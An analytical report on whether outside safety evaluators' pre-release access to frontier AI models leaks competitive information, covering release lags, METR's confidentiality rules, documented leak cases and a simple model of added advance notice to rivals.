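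| o3 | by 20 December 2024 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 0 | 117 |
| GPT-5 | by 12 February 2025 | 12 February 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 | 176 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 February 2025 (press) | 24 February 2025 | 24 February 2025 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | about 3 April 2025 (anonymous test) | 14 April 2025 | 14 April 2025 | about 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | by 5 December 2025 (press) | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 6 | 0 |
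| Claude Mythos Preview | 26 March 2026 (own error) | 7 April 2026 | selected organisations only | 12 | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | by 7 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | from 3 September 2026, in stages | 0 | 27 |

For the nine models that went on general release, the median time from first report to release was 27 days, with a range of six days to six months. The gaps were longest when the press learned a project's code name early, as with GPT-4.5, or when OpenAI itself talked about the next model, as with o3 and GPT-5. If the first report on Q* counts as a report on o1-preview, that model's gap grows from 62 days to 295.

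Outside testers often got access to a model after the public had heard of it. METR first saw o1-preview nine days before release, seven weeks after the Strawberry story, and saw GPT-5 about five months after Altman announced it. By then the testers could not have told a rival anything new about the model's existence, but they could still have described how well it performed.

### How long the information stays valuable

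Knowledge of a capability loses most of its value once competitors have matched it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead in turn, for a median of about seven weeks each. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of the 17, at 98 days.

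The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead changed hands 17 times, but several of those changes were between models from the same company, such as from OpenAI's o1-mini to o1. The website Globaia, using Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between companies since GPT-4, apparently over a slightly longer period.

A company's lead can last much longer than a single model's. On Epoch's scores as of June 2026, Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and lost it to OpenAI 23 days later. OpenAI then stayed ahead with one model after another for the remaining six months of the data. But some of the margins were tiny. On a slightly earlier set of scores, Google regained the lead with Gemini 3.1 Pro for two weeks in February and March 2026. Epoch counts any higher score as a new lead, even when the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

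Companies behind the leader reach its past level fairly quickly. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough upper limit on how long this takes, since their makers usually have less computing power than the leading companies. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI calculated how long ago the best closed model of the time was last statistically indistinguishable from that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher. A similar calculation for January 2023 to October 2025 gave three months.

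Other comparisons give longer lags:

- Cyber abilities: six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK AISI found four to seven months, down from six to ten, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported.
- Chinese models compared with American ones: seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI.

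Epoch warns that its four-month figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

The release dates of the first reasoning models show how long a developer can keep its lead in a new kind of ability. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of a comparable model 69 days later, Google followed after 98 days, and Anthropic after 165 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a competitor had learned three months before the release exactly what o1-preview could do, it might have caught up roughly three months sooner.

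Knowing a lot about a rival isn't enough to overtake it. Nine months after Meta hired people who had worked on its competitors' models, it released Muse Spark, which scored 154.6 on Epoch's index when the leader had 157.9. Meta was also rebuilding its AI group during those months, so we can't tell from the result how much the recruits' knowledge helped.

### What rumours leave out

The strongest argument for secrecy is that a competitor learns less from all these routes together than from one person who has tested the model. Reuters published the gist of OpenAI's reasoning work ten months before o1-preview came out, yet competitors still took two to five months after the release to produce something similar. They could read that OpenAI had a model good at mathematics, but they couldn't tell how good it was, whether the method would extend to programming, or whether the story was exaggerated.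 A tester with measured scores could have answered all three questions.

Confirmation is valuable because many rumours are wrong. A competitor that has read five conflicting reports about a launch can learn which one to believe from a single reliable person. Public leaks can therefore make a private leak more useful, since a tester need only answer yes or no to give a rival something to act on.

The short leads that Epoch measured can also support the case for secrecy. If the typical leading model stays ahead for seven weeks, giving rivals four weeks' warning could cut that lead by more than half. But only a rival with an almost finished model could respond that quickly, as OpenAI appears to have done with GPT-5.2 after Google's release.

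Developers provide measured results for routine upgrades before launch, through anonymous testing and early-access programmes. A researcher's test scores would be more careful, but a rival's engineers could work out much the same from a few hundred questions on a leaderboard. The case for treating these scores as commercially sensitive is much stronger for models that never appear on a leaderboard and that few customers see, so its overall strength depends on how many such models there are.

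### Whether developers are holding models back for longer

Nobody publishes the release lag systematically, and the available figures don't all measure the same thing. Some count from the end of training and others from first use inside the company:

- GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and came out in March 2023, about seven months later.
- Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier. If he meant the version released in June 2024, the lag was two to five months.
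- OpenAI released o3 almost four months after announcing it, in a different version from the one it had first shown.
- Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, and still hadn't released it to the public four months later.

These figures show no steady growth. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also appear to have been used internally before release, but doesn't give the durations. Testing dates give only a minimum duration, such as 28 days for GPT-5.

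Frequent releases don't prove that the lag between internal use and release is short. Anthropic was releasing a new model every six to ten weeks, but when it released Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and Opus 4.8 in May, its staff were already using Mythos, a stronger model it had held back.

The US government has also started to lengthen the delay. AI Futures Notes cites American export controls on Claude Fable, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, and restrictions on the release of GPT-5.6. It argues that such delays may do more harm than good unless developers also slow their own use of the models, because a growing gap leaves the public and outside researchers less able to see what is coming.

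Some evidence from early 2026 suggests that the gap between companies' internal models and publicly known ones was still small. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to an apparently machine-made summary on URIBurner, METR found none that was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May. Those included Anthropic's Mythos, which wasn't on sale but had published test results. On that evidence, competitors could have read about models roughly as good as any the four companies were using.

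*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear view on whether developers would keep models capable of AI research to themselves. Half expected that they would, and 20% expected a public release. One predicted that companies would train a large model and sell only smaller ones that had learned from it (distillation). Selling the large model would let competitors distil it too. Participants also named pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about capabilities.

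If developers keep their models secret, as some expect, rivals will learn less through several of the usual routes. There will be no launch date for reporters to discover, no anonymous entry on a leaderboard and fewer early-access customers. Staff who move between companies will still know about the models, as will some cloud partners and regulators. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But competitors will find it harder to learn what a model can do, so an accurate account from an outside tester will be worth more to them than it is today.

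Mythos is only a partial example of such a model. Within six weeks of its first internal use, the public knew its name, its test scores and its most dangerous ability, partly because Anthropic wanted defenders to prepare. A company that kept a model secret to speed up its own research would not have that reason to talk about it.

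## What binds outside safety researchers, and whether they have leaked

Outside testers keep what they know about an unreleased model secret because they have signed a contract with the developer and because their own organisations limit who is told what. METR has published the fullest description of such limits, giving its rules as of 17 February 2026.

### METR's rules

METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, ranging from public to open only to a few people inside METR. Facts about unreleased models go in the most restricted level, including what a model can do, when METR is testing it and which company made it. Competitors would want most of these facts, and only the researchers who work on an evaluation may know them.

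METR gives each unreleased model an animal code name, such as "playful-panda". Staff use it even when both speakers know which model they mean, and they call the developer "the playful-panda lab". Only people working on the evaluation can send the model prompts or read its answers, and they use a private copy of METR's code. Slack channels and documents have their confidentiality level as a prefix, so staff don't have to remember what is secret. Nobody can share a document outside METR without first marking it for release.

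Code names protect less in a small organisation than in a large one. METR lists only 27 technical staff on its website, so colleagues may well guess who is testing what.

Much of the policy covers what staff say in conversation. During training, a colleague questions each new employee as a curious outsider might, and the policy supplies standard replies. Staff may comment on a developer only from public information. They can say that METR found one company's model stronger than another's on autonomy tasks, but they should avoid saying that no company has anything that comes close to doing a certain task. An engineer at a developer could take such a remark as a report on every competitor, even though it names no model.

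METR also warns staff about slips that are easy to make:

- A calendar entry with a revealing name can appear on the screen outside a meeting room.
- Someone who readily says that METR doesn't have a certain model gives something away when he won't say the same about another.
- Rooms may have poor soundproofing.
- A forecast on a public prediction market may draw on inside knowledge.

METR logs slips and near misses and reviews them. It doesn't say how many it has logged, so outsiders can't tell how often the rules fail.

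METR's technical controls are like those of a careful software company. Staff log in with phishing-resistant keys, mostly from approved devices that run only approved programs. A proxy server checks every request to a model. Activity logs feed a monitoring system, and alerts left unresolved for 12 hours go to someone more senior or get extra attention. METR also commissions or runs security tests and audits at least once a year. It has a SOC 2 Type I certification, meaning an auditor judged its controls suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report would also have covered whether they worked over a period of months.

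METR may be much better prepared than the typical outside researcher. A university group with a few weeks' access to a model may have no code names, no monitoring and no security staff.

### What developers ask testers to sign

OpenAI's testers sign NDAs, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from their contracts. The contracts treat OpenAI's unreleased models, the models' outputs, the tester's own work and the contract terms as confidential. Testers may not use any of this "commercially or otherwise" except to do the contracted work, and they need OpenAI's written approval before they publish.

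The ban on other uses goes further than a promise of secrecy because it would also bar a tester from trading any company's shares based on a test result. It therefore avoids the uncertainty left by Mark Cuban's case.

Under one of the excerpts, the duty of confidence ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain secret. Launch dates and test scores usually lose their value long before then. The limit could matter for a model that OpenAI kept internal for more than two years, although OpenAI would probably argue that the model's abilities were a trade secret. The excerpts require testers to do whatever is "reasonably necessary" to protect the information, but don't name any particular security measures.

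By default, OpenAI gives testers models that it intends to release or that are ready for release, and it provides further access only when an evaluation requires it. Most of its testers therefore learn about models that the public will soon see.

OpenAI has also invited applications from researchers it had no existing arrangement with. In December 2024, the month it announced o3, it published *Early access for safety testing*, which let safety and security researchers apply until 10 January 2025 for early access to its next models. It suggested that they build new evaluations or controlled demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The invitation doesn't mention confidentiality, though successful applicants presumably had to sign a confidentiality agreement.

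Other developers have published less about their contracts. METR says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each decided which of their own non-public facts its *Frontier Risk Report* could include, but that none had the right to approve the whole report. Anthropic also seems to hide product names from testers. TestingCatalog's *Anthropic tests Jupiter-v1-p ahead of its developer conference* (2026) reports that Anthropic gives planet names to the versions it sends to red teams.

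Terms for creative testers were looser. OpenAI told The Decoder in 2024 that artists with early access to Sora, its video generator, only had to use it responsibly and keep confidential details private.

### The controls RUSI's taskforce proposes

RUSI, the defence think tank, held three workshops between October and December 2025 on how to give outsiders access to frontier AI models safely. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) presents the results and draws on 39 experts, including some from frontier developers. Google supported the project and has an interest in how dangerous evaluators' access looks, since it decides whether to grant it, although the paper states that its views aren't necessarily Google's.

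Hurel and colleagues name seven categories of risk:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities by someone who learns enough about how the developer built it;
- tampering with the model;
- getting round its safeguards;
- accidental exposure of information;
- theft of login credentials;
- access that continues after it should have ended.

Most of these concern the model itself or the methods behind it. The main source of pre-release capability information is evaluation results, which Hurel and colleagues say reveal a developer's "capability landscape and development trajectory". They rate access to those results as a high risk for accidental exposure and a medium risk for reconstruction. But overall, they consider evaluation results and the ability to query a model the least risky kinds of access, and the ability to modify a model's internals the most risky. The ratings are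 expert judgements that the paper calls indicative, but they come from a project with a developer's backing, and they place the access that most capability testers need at the safer end.

For each risk the paper proposes technical, procedural and contractual controls. The ones most relevant to keeping a model's abilities and launch plans secret are these:

| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
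|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental exposure | secure computing environments, tools that stop data leaving | security training, a plan for unexpected discoveries | duty to report incidents, joint security standards |
| Stolen credentials | multifactor login, hardware keys, the minimum access needed | training, monitoring for unusual activity | duty to report breaches, security assessment before access |
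| Access that continues too long | credentials that expire automatically | regular checks, a checklist for ending access | fixed end dates, termination procedures |
| Reconstruction of capabilities | interfaces limited to the agreed test | need-to-know approval, review of the tester's queries | ban on logging data that would help copy the model |

Hurel and colleagues make the developer alone responsible for all the technical controls, and make developers and evaluators share responsibility for nearly all the others. This matters for small research groups, because they don't have to build a secure environment if the developer provides one.

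The technical controls cannot stop a researcher from telling a friend what a model can do. To prevent that, the developer has to rely on vetting, limiting who knows, and the contract.

### Disclosures by artists, contractors and others

The best-documented case of testers deliberately exposing an unreleased model involved artists. Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that on 26 November 2024 a group with early access to Sora put a tool online that let anyone generate videos with it. They were protesting what they saw as unpaid work and pressure to praise the product. At least two of them belonged to the early-access programme, according to Data Phoenix. Their public letter, signed by more than 600 people, said that OpenAI had to approve Sora's outputs before they could circulate widely.

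The tool stayed online for about three hours, Digital Trends reported. OpenAI had shown Sora to the public in February, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024), so its existence wasn't a secret. But competitors could have seen how good the current version was 13 days before OpenAI released Sora on 9 December. The embarrassment probably hurt OpenAI more than anything rivals learned. OpenAI apparently cut off access for all the early users, including those not involved in the leak.

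The artists said in their letter that OpenAI had promised them roles as "early testers, red teamers, and creative partners", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s Sora video generator (briefly) leaked in protest by early users*. But they were complaining about pay and publicity, and they weren't evaluating the model's safety.

A handful of people in a private online group gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). They got in partly because one member was a third-party contractor for Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). By the time Bloomberg broke the story, the group had used the model regularly for two weeks, though not for cybersecurity.

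Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a supplier's systems, so it may have learned of the problem from the press. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that Anthropic had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems. Anthropic had already published Mythos's test scores, so the unauthorized users gained little information that wasn't public. No competitor is known to have taken part, but one that did could have tested the restricted model for two weeks.

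The nearest case involving approved researchers came in 2023, when Meta distributed its LLaMA model to outside researchers and somebody put the whole model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues count the leak as accidental exposure because Meta hadn't protected the files adequately. The person who posted them hasn't come forward. Meta had already published LLaMA's test results when it began sharing the model, so the leak gave competitors the weights but no advance knowledge of what the model could do. A developer can prevent this kind of leak by letting researchers query a model without sending them a copy.

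### Disclosures by red-teamers and safety evaluators

Nathan Labenz is the closest example of a named safety tester telling people outside a developer about an unreleased model. In August 2022 OpenAI gave his company, Waymark, a customer preview of the model it later released as GPT-4. He asked to join the safety review and spent two months on the red team of about 30 people. He gave his account in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, and 80,000 Hours dates his interview on the subject to 22 November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

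Labenz became convinced that OpenAI didn't have the model under control, and the staff he dealt with wouldn't discuss their safety plans. He described GPT-4 to a few friends in AI safety research, who advised him to speak to the board. He then spoke to one board member, who hadn't used the model. Another red-teamer told OpenAI about the conversations, and OpenAI removed Labenz from the project. He considered going to the press or Congress but decided against it.

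Labenz says his friends had heard rumours about GPT-4 but no credible summary of what it could do. He gave them one at least four months before GPT-4 came out in March 2023. That summary would have been more useful to a competitor than the rumours. Labenz doesn't say where his friends worked, so we don't know whether any of them worked for a competitor, and there is no known harm to OpenAI from what he told them.

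Anonymous red-teamers may have disclosed more about Claude. In mid-2025, TestingCatalog, a website that tracks unreleased AI products, reported in *Claude Neptune v3 shows major math gains in red team testing* that testers had found a new Claude model about as good at mathematics as OpenAI's o3. The article also described guidance that Anthropic had given the testers. In *Red teams access Niptune v3 in lead-up to new Claude model*, TestingCatalog inferred from the tests that Claude 4.1 or 4.2 would arrive within weeks, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August. According to TestingCatalog, an earlier round under the same code name was due to end on 18 May, and Claude 4 came out on 22 May. Anyone who had noticed that launches followed soon after testing could have guessed the Claude 4 launch date to within a week or so.

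Another leak seemed to happen in June 2026, involving a model named Oceanus. The name appeared in Anthropic's developer console on 3 June, and people began posting what they said were samples of its output, according to TestingCatalog's *Anthropic started red teaming new Mythos models, first results* (2026). Cyber Security News reported a claim that somebody had resold access through a Chinese proxy service within hours of the model reaching red-teamers. Nobody has publicly identified the seller, and VPN Central's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions* advised readers to treat the reports carefully.

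These reports are weak evidence about any individual tester, because some of the information came from Anthropic's console and the anonymous sources described as testers may not have been testers. Together, the reports still make it likely that at least a few red-teamers have talked. Their disclosures would have helped a rival a little, by revealing roughly how good a routine upgrade was and that it was a few weeks away.

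Staff at dedicated evaluation organisations have a cleaner record. There seems to be no published account of anyone at METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio or the British and American government institutes passing on information a rival could use about an unreleased model.

### How much the clean record proves

UK AISI assessed only 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Suppose all 30 were unreleased at the time, which overstates the number, and each test had the same chance of causing a leak. If that chance were 10%, the probability of no leaks would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If it were 5%, the probability would be about 21%. A clean record over 30 tests therefore makes a leak rate of 10% or more unlikely, but it is compatible with a rate of 5%.

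That calculation also assumes that every leak comes to light. If only one in four did, a true rate of 20% would produce the same public record as a 5% rate with perfect detection. Labenz's disclosure could easily have stayed hidden. OpenAI found out because a colleague reported him, and the public found out because he told the story a year later. Sidney Gilman's leaks led to huge share sales, which left records. A researcher who answers a question from a friend at a rival company creates no such record, and neither of them has reason to mention it.

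Developers have a motive to publicise leaks by evaluators, since a proven case would be their best argument for refusing access. No developer appears to have done so, which is mild evidence that they know of no serious leak, although a company might also keep quiet to avoid drawing attention to what got out.

### Whether outsiders are riskier than staff

An employee of one AI developer can leak that company's plans, but an evaluator who works with several can also reveal how they compare. For its risk report, METR saw the internal models of four competitors, along with non-public information about how each company used AI. It wrote each company a private report and tried not to invite comparisons in the public one. But it couldn't keep everything about each company within a separate team, because someone had to see all four companies' information to write about the industry as a whole.

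Information could also pass between companies without anyone breaking a rule. An evaluator who has seen one company's model do something new may press the next company harder to test for it, and that company's staff may wonder whether a competitor's model has done it.

Developers already accept this risk from others. Chatbot Arena tests unreleased models from many competitors and, according to LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, publishes results only for models that are publicly available. In early 2025 it evaluated nine unreleased models for one company, Cohere. Banks and cloud suppliers also serve several developers at once. An evaluator that works with all the developers has a strong reason to be careful, since a single confirmed leak could end its access to all of them. Google planned to leave Scale AI merely because Meta had bought a large stake in it. METR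 has no such owner and takes no funding from AI companies, though it accepts large amounts of free model use from them.

Researchers also change jobs. Developers want to hire the people who are best at testing models, and an evaluator who joins OpenAI would still know what she saw at Anthropic. A contract would still forbid her to pass it on, but the contract excerpts OpenAI has published don't require a gap between testing its models and joining a competitor. Engineers who move directly between developers pose the same problem, usually with far more detailed knowledge. METR tries to reduce the temptation to leave, and its *Careers* page describes base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI and sold all her OpenAI shares to avoid a real or apparent conflict of interest.

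A more distinctive risk is that outside researchers want to publish. Their reputations depend on published findings, while a developer's staff can have good careers without publishing anything about an unreleased model. Drafts circulate, and a conference talk can hint at unpublished results. But researchers normally need the developer's approval first, and most evaluations come out with the model or after it, when the capabilities they describe are no longer secret.

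Disclosures made out of conscience are harder to prevent by contract. A researcher who believes that a company is about to do something dangerous may feel obliged to speak, as Labenz did when he went to the company's own board. Such a researcher would be more likely to approach a regulator or a journalist than a competitor, but a public warning would also inform competitors. A reliable way to raise concerns inside the company or with a regulator would make public disclosure less likely.

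Outside organisations also have less money for security, so a thief who wants to know about four large companies' models might find it easier to break into one nonprofit than into all four companies. METR lets only the relevant team see a model's answers, which should limit what a thief could learn from one stolen account. Large companies leak information too. Anthropic accidentally leaked the Mythos draft and Claude Code's source.

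A developer can remove much of the difference by having outsiders work on the developer's equipment, as Anthropic did when it gave six METR researchers company laptops. The risk per person is probably highest for freelance red-teamers and small academic groups, who log in from their own computers, may never meet anyone at the developer, and have less to lose than METR if a leak ends their access.

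## Estimating the harm that outside researchers would add

The average harm that outside researchers add by leaking depends on how prone the developer already is to leaks, how many outsiders know about the model, how long before release they know, and how readily they talk. A short calculation can combine these factors, but nobody has measured them, so every input is an assumption and the results mostly show which inputs matter.

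### The formula

Let *T* be the release lag in days, counted from the model's first use inside the company. Suppose that on any day when rivals don't yet know about the model, there is a constant chance *r* that they find out. If *r* is 1/60, they take 60 days on average to learn of a model that stays unreleased. The expected advance notice follows in four steps:

1. The chance that rivals still don't know after *t* days is (1 − *r*)^*t*, which is very close to e^(−*rt*) when *r* is small.
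2. The chance that they do know by then is 1 − e^(−*rt*).
3. Advance notice is the number of days before release on which rivals already know. Each day counts as one if they know and zero if they don't, so on average it contributes the chance that they know on that day.
4. Adding up these chances from day 0 to day *T* gives *T* minus the total of e^(−*rt*) over the same days, and that total is (1 − e^(−*rT*))/*r*.

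Expected advance notice = *T* − (1 − e^(−*rT*))/*r*

The rival gets no notice if nobody leaks and the whole of *T* if the model leaks at once. Outsiders who get access on the first day add their own leak rate *s*, so *r* becomes *r* + *s*. The harm they add is the extra notice multiplied by what a day of notice is worth to the rival, with the rival's gain as a rough stand-in for the developer's loss.

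### Three cases

This estimate uses a release lag of 90 days. In the LessWrong essay *Model access for third-parties*, Nardo (2026) guesses that public models will lag the best internal ones by three to six months, so 90 days is at the short end.

A developer of ordinary leakiness has an *r* of 1/60 a day, which gives rivals a 78% chance of knowing about the model by release day. If the developer has 3,000 staff who account for half of all leakage, with customers, suppliers and everyone else accounting for the rest, each employee leaks at a rate of 1/360,000 a day. Fifty outsiders who are as careful as staff would add 1/7,200 a day to *r*, and fifty who leak ten times as readily would add 1/720.

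The last row of the table assumes the same leakier outsiders but a closely held model. Here *r* is 1/600, so rivals have only a 14% chance of hearing about the model within 90 days if no outsider has access.

| | Rate without outsiders | Rate outsiders add | Notice without outsiders | Notice with outsiders | Extra notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary secrecy, careful outsiders | 1/60 | 1/7,200 | 43.4 days | 43.6 days | 0.2 days |
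| Ordinary secrecy, leakier outsiders | 1/60 | 1/720 | 43.4 days | 45.5 days | 2.1 days |
| Closely held model, leakier outsiders | 1/600 | 1/720 | 6.4 days | 11.3 days | 4.9 days |

These averages cover many models for which outsiders make no difference and a few for which they make a large one, so a developer that gives access takes a small chance of a substantial leak. Under ordinary secrecy, careful outsiders are the first source for about one model in 155, and the rival then gains about five weeks on average. Leakier outsiders are first for about one model in 16. With the closely held model, the figure is one in nine, and the average gain is more than six weeks.

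In both rows for the leakier outsiders, there is about a 12% chance that at least one of them talks within 90 days. Under ordinary secrecy, rivals have already heard before the outsider talks in nearly half of those cases, and in more than half of the rest they would have heard before release anyway. When the model is closely held, the outsider's leak comes first more than nine times in ten, and rivals would seldom have heard otherwise. The argument that rivals learn anyway is therefore weakest for the models that are otherwise best kept secret, which are the ones a developer has most reason to protect.

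The size of that effect depends on how discreet the outsiders are. In the last row, everybody else is ten times more discreet about the closely held model but the outsiders are as likely to talk as before, which makes each outsider 100 times as likely as an employee to do so. If the outsiders also became ten times more discreet, they would add half a day of notice instead of 4.9 days. A developer that protects a model with small teams, code names and its own equipment can require the same precautions of outsiders. The 4.9-day figure applies if it doesn't, or if the outsiders ignore the rules.

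### Current headcounts

The assumed 3,000 staff matches one published count for Anthropic. *Anthropic* (Palazzolo, 2026), an organisation chart at The Information, listed around 3,000 employees in May 2026. The company's registration statement gave 5,300 at the end of September, so either Anthropic grew very fast over the summer or the chart was out of date. *OpenAI* (Palazzolo, 2026) put OpenAI's workforce at roughly 4,500 in July, well short of the company's year-end target of 8,000.

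With 50 outsiders and the same assumptions, the extra notice in days is:

| Staff | Ordinary secrecy, careful outsiders | Ordinary secrecy, leakier outsiders | Closely held model, leakier outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (assumed above) | 0.22 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| 4,500 (OpenAI, July 2026) | 0.15 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 5,300 (Anthropic, September 2026) | 0.12 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 8,000 (OpenAI's target) | 0.08 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

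A larger staff makes the outsiders look safer because the same assumed leakage is spread over more people, which lowers the rate per person. But total headcount overstates how many people know about an unreleased model. If only 300 of the 3,000 staff know about a model and they still account for half of its leakage, each of them leaks at ten times the rate assumed in the first case. Fifty outsiders who are as careful as those 300 then add 2.1 days.

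We can use Anthropic's revenue to convert these figures roughly into dollars. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that the company took in $16.286 billion in the six months to 30 June 2026, or about $90 million a day. Suppose a day of notice to rivals costs Anthropic 1% of a day's revenue. With 5,300 staff, the expected loss per model is about $110,000 with careful outsiders, $1.1 million with outsiders who leak more, and $2.5 million for the closely held model. If a day of notice costs 10% of a day's revenue instead, these losses are ten times larger, but even the largest is less than a third of one day's revenue. A company that expects a new model to transform its business might put the cost of notice much higher.

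### Whether a fifth as many outsiders would add little risk

A commenter on Nardo's essay who supports wider access for safety researchers argues that a company could let outsiders in without much increase in actual risk if they were far fewer than the employees with access, say a fifth as many. The commenter is writing about the dangers of access in general. They mention that interfaces that let customers train a model further could expose trade secrets or help people misuse the model, but they don't discuss leaks of launch plans.

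The formula gives some support to the same argument about leaks. Adding 600 outsiders to a staff of 3,000 would raise the total rate of leakage by a tenth if they were as careful as staff, because staff account for only half of it. That is far more outsiders than the few dozen people at METR or the six at Apollo Research who have had access. Expected notice would rise by 2.5 days, or about 6%, under ordinary secrecy, and by 0.6 days for a closely held model if the outsiders were as discreet about it as staff.

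But the argument holds only if outsiders are about as careful as employees. If those 600 people leaked ten times as readily as employees, expected notice under ordinary secrecy would rise by 18 days. Freelance testers could plausibly leak that much more readily than staff.

The number of outside researchers also has to be compared with the number of employees who have access, which can shrink. Another argument in the same discussion is that the leading company may one day restrict its best models to fewer and fewer of its own staff, perhaps in secret. Fifty outsiders would add one person for every 60 employees if 3,000 employees use the model, but one for every five if only 250 do.

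The commenter also expects access to get safer over time, because companies will want to rely less on trusting employees and more on systems that stay secure even if an adversary has an employee's access. Outsiders could then use the same systems. This is a good reason to expect less risk of theft or misuse, but it doesn't help much with news, which people can pass on in conversation. *Labs should give deeper model access to independent safety researchers* similarly argues that a company can give limited access to a "moderate number" of researchers and keep control of the model. That argument doesn't address what those researchers might say either.

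### How long the outsiders know

All the cases so far assume that outsiders get access on the model's first day, but most outside testers have had a model for a couple of weeks at most before release. If the 50 leakier outsiders get access only 14 days before launch, they add about 45 minutes of expected notice under ordinary secrecy, compared with 2.1 days when they have access throughout. For the closely held model, they add less than three hours. Their chance of leaking falls to about 2% because they have less time, and a leak during those two weeks gives a rival a week's notice on average.

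Longer arrangements add more, but they often involve few people. Suppose METR's six researchers at Anthropic learn of a model on its first day, 90 days before release. Anthropic has 5,300 staff, so if the six are as careful as employees, they add about 20 minutes of notice under ordinary secrecy. If they are ten times as likely to leak, they add about three and a half hours, or eight hours for the closely held model.

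When a model is closely held and *rT* and *sT* are small, the extra notice is roughly *sT*²/2, so doubling the release lag nearly quadruples it. With a lag of 180 days, the long end of Nardo's guess, 50 leakier outsiders add 17 days of notice, compared with 4.9 days at a 90-day lag. Under ordinary secrecy, they add 3.8 days at a 180-day lag and 2.1 days at a 90-day lag.

If the developer never releases the model, there is no launch date to count back from, so a better measure is the chance that rivals hear about the model at all. For the closely held model, that chance within a year is 46% without outsiders and 67% with the 50 leakier outsiders. This large difference comes from giving 50 people continuous access for a year. A developer could reduce it by admitting a team of six or by limiting each team to a few weeks.

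### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats rivals as either knowing or not knowing, so it doesn't distinguish a rumour from a tester's measured scores. Rivals may hear about a model at a rate of 1/60 and get reliable measurements of it at about 1/600. If so, the larger figures for the closely held model apply to measured capability even when the model's name has been in the press for months. They apply less to a routine upgrade already on a public leaderboard.

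Adding *s* to *r* assumes that leaks happen independently, and some don't. A reporter who has part of a story will call people who might confirm it, so one leak can prompt another. The second leak gives rivals little extra notice that the model exists, but it may make a doubtful rumour credible enough for them to act on. Leaks can also share a cause, such as a single break-in at an evaluator that works with several developers. The average harm per model could be the same as with separate leaks, but the worst case would be much worse.

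The rate probably isn't constant either. More people hear about a model as launch approaches, including cloud suppliers and early-access customers. If nobody outside the company hears anything for the first 60 days, and rivals then learn at a rate of 1/20 a day for the last 30, rivals have the same 78% chance of knowing by release, but their expected notice falls from 43.4 days to 14.5. Fifty leakier outsiders with access from the first day now add 3.9 days instead of 2.1, because they are the only source for two months. Early access by outsiders therefore looks worse than it does under a constant rate, and access shortly before launch looks even more harmless.

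Some rivals will learn about a model and do nothing, perhaps because they don't believe the news or have no model close enough to finished to respond with. If only one rival in three acts, all the losses fall by two-thirds, whichever outsiders are involved. The formula also gives the same loss for a private leak to one company as for a press story that reaches all of them. A researcher who tells a friend at one rival does less damage than a newspaper story, unless that rival is the only one able to use the information.

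Some days of notice also matter more than others. A rival that wants to launch on the same day needs to know the date a week or two ahead, and hearing it two months ahead adds little. In that case, the chance that the rival knows in time may be a better measure of harm than the number of days. If it has to know by 14 days before launch, careful outsiders raise that chance from 71.8% to 72.1% under ordinary secrecy, and leakier outsiders raise it to 74.6%. For the closely held model, leakier outsiders raise it from 12% to 21%. The number of days remains the better measure for a model with a new kind of ability.

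### Data that could replace the assumptions

Developers could supply most of the missing numbers from their own records:

- **The release lag.** A company knows when staff first used each model and could publish the date on release day.
- **Who knew, and when.** Access logs show how many employees, contractors and customers could use a model each week. People who only heard about it are harder to count, but the logs would still be a much better starting point than total headcount.
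- **Where leaks came from.** Companies investigate leaks, and they could publish how many they traced to staff, suppliers, customers and outside testers, without naming anyone. A count of leaks whose source they never found would help too.
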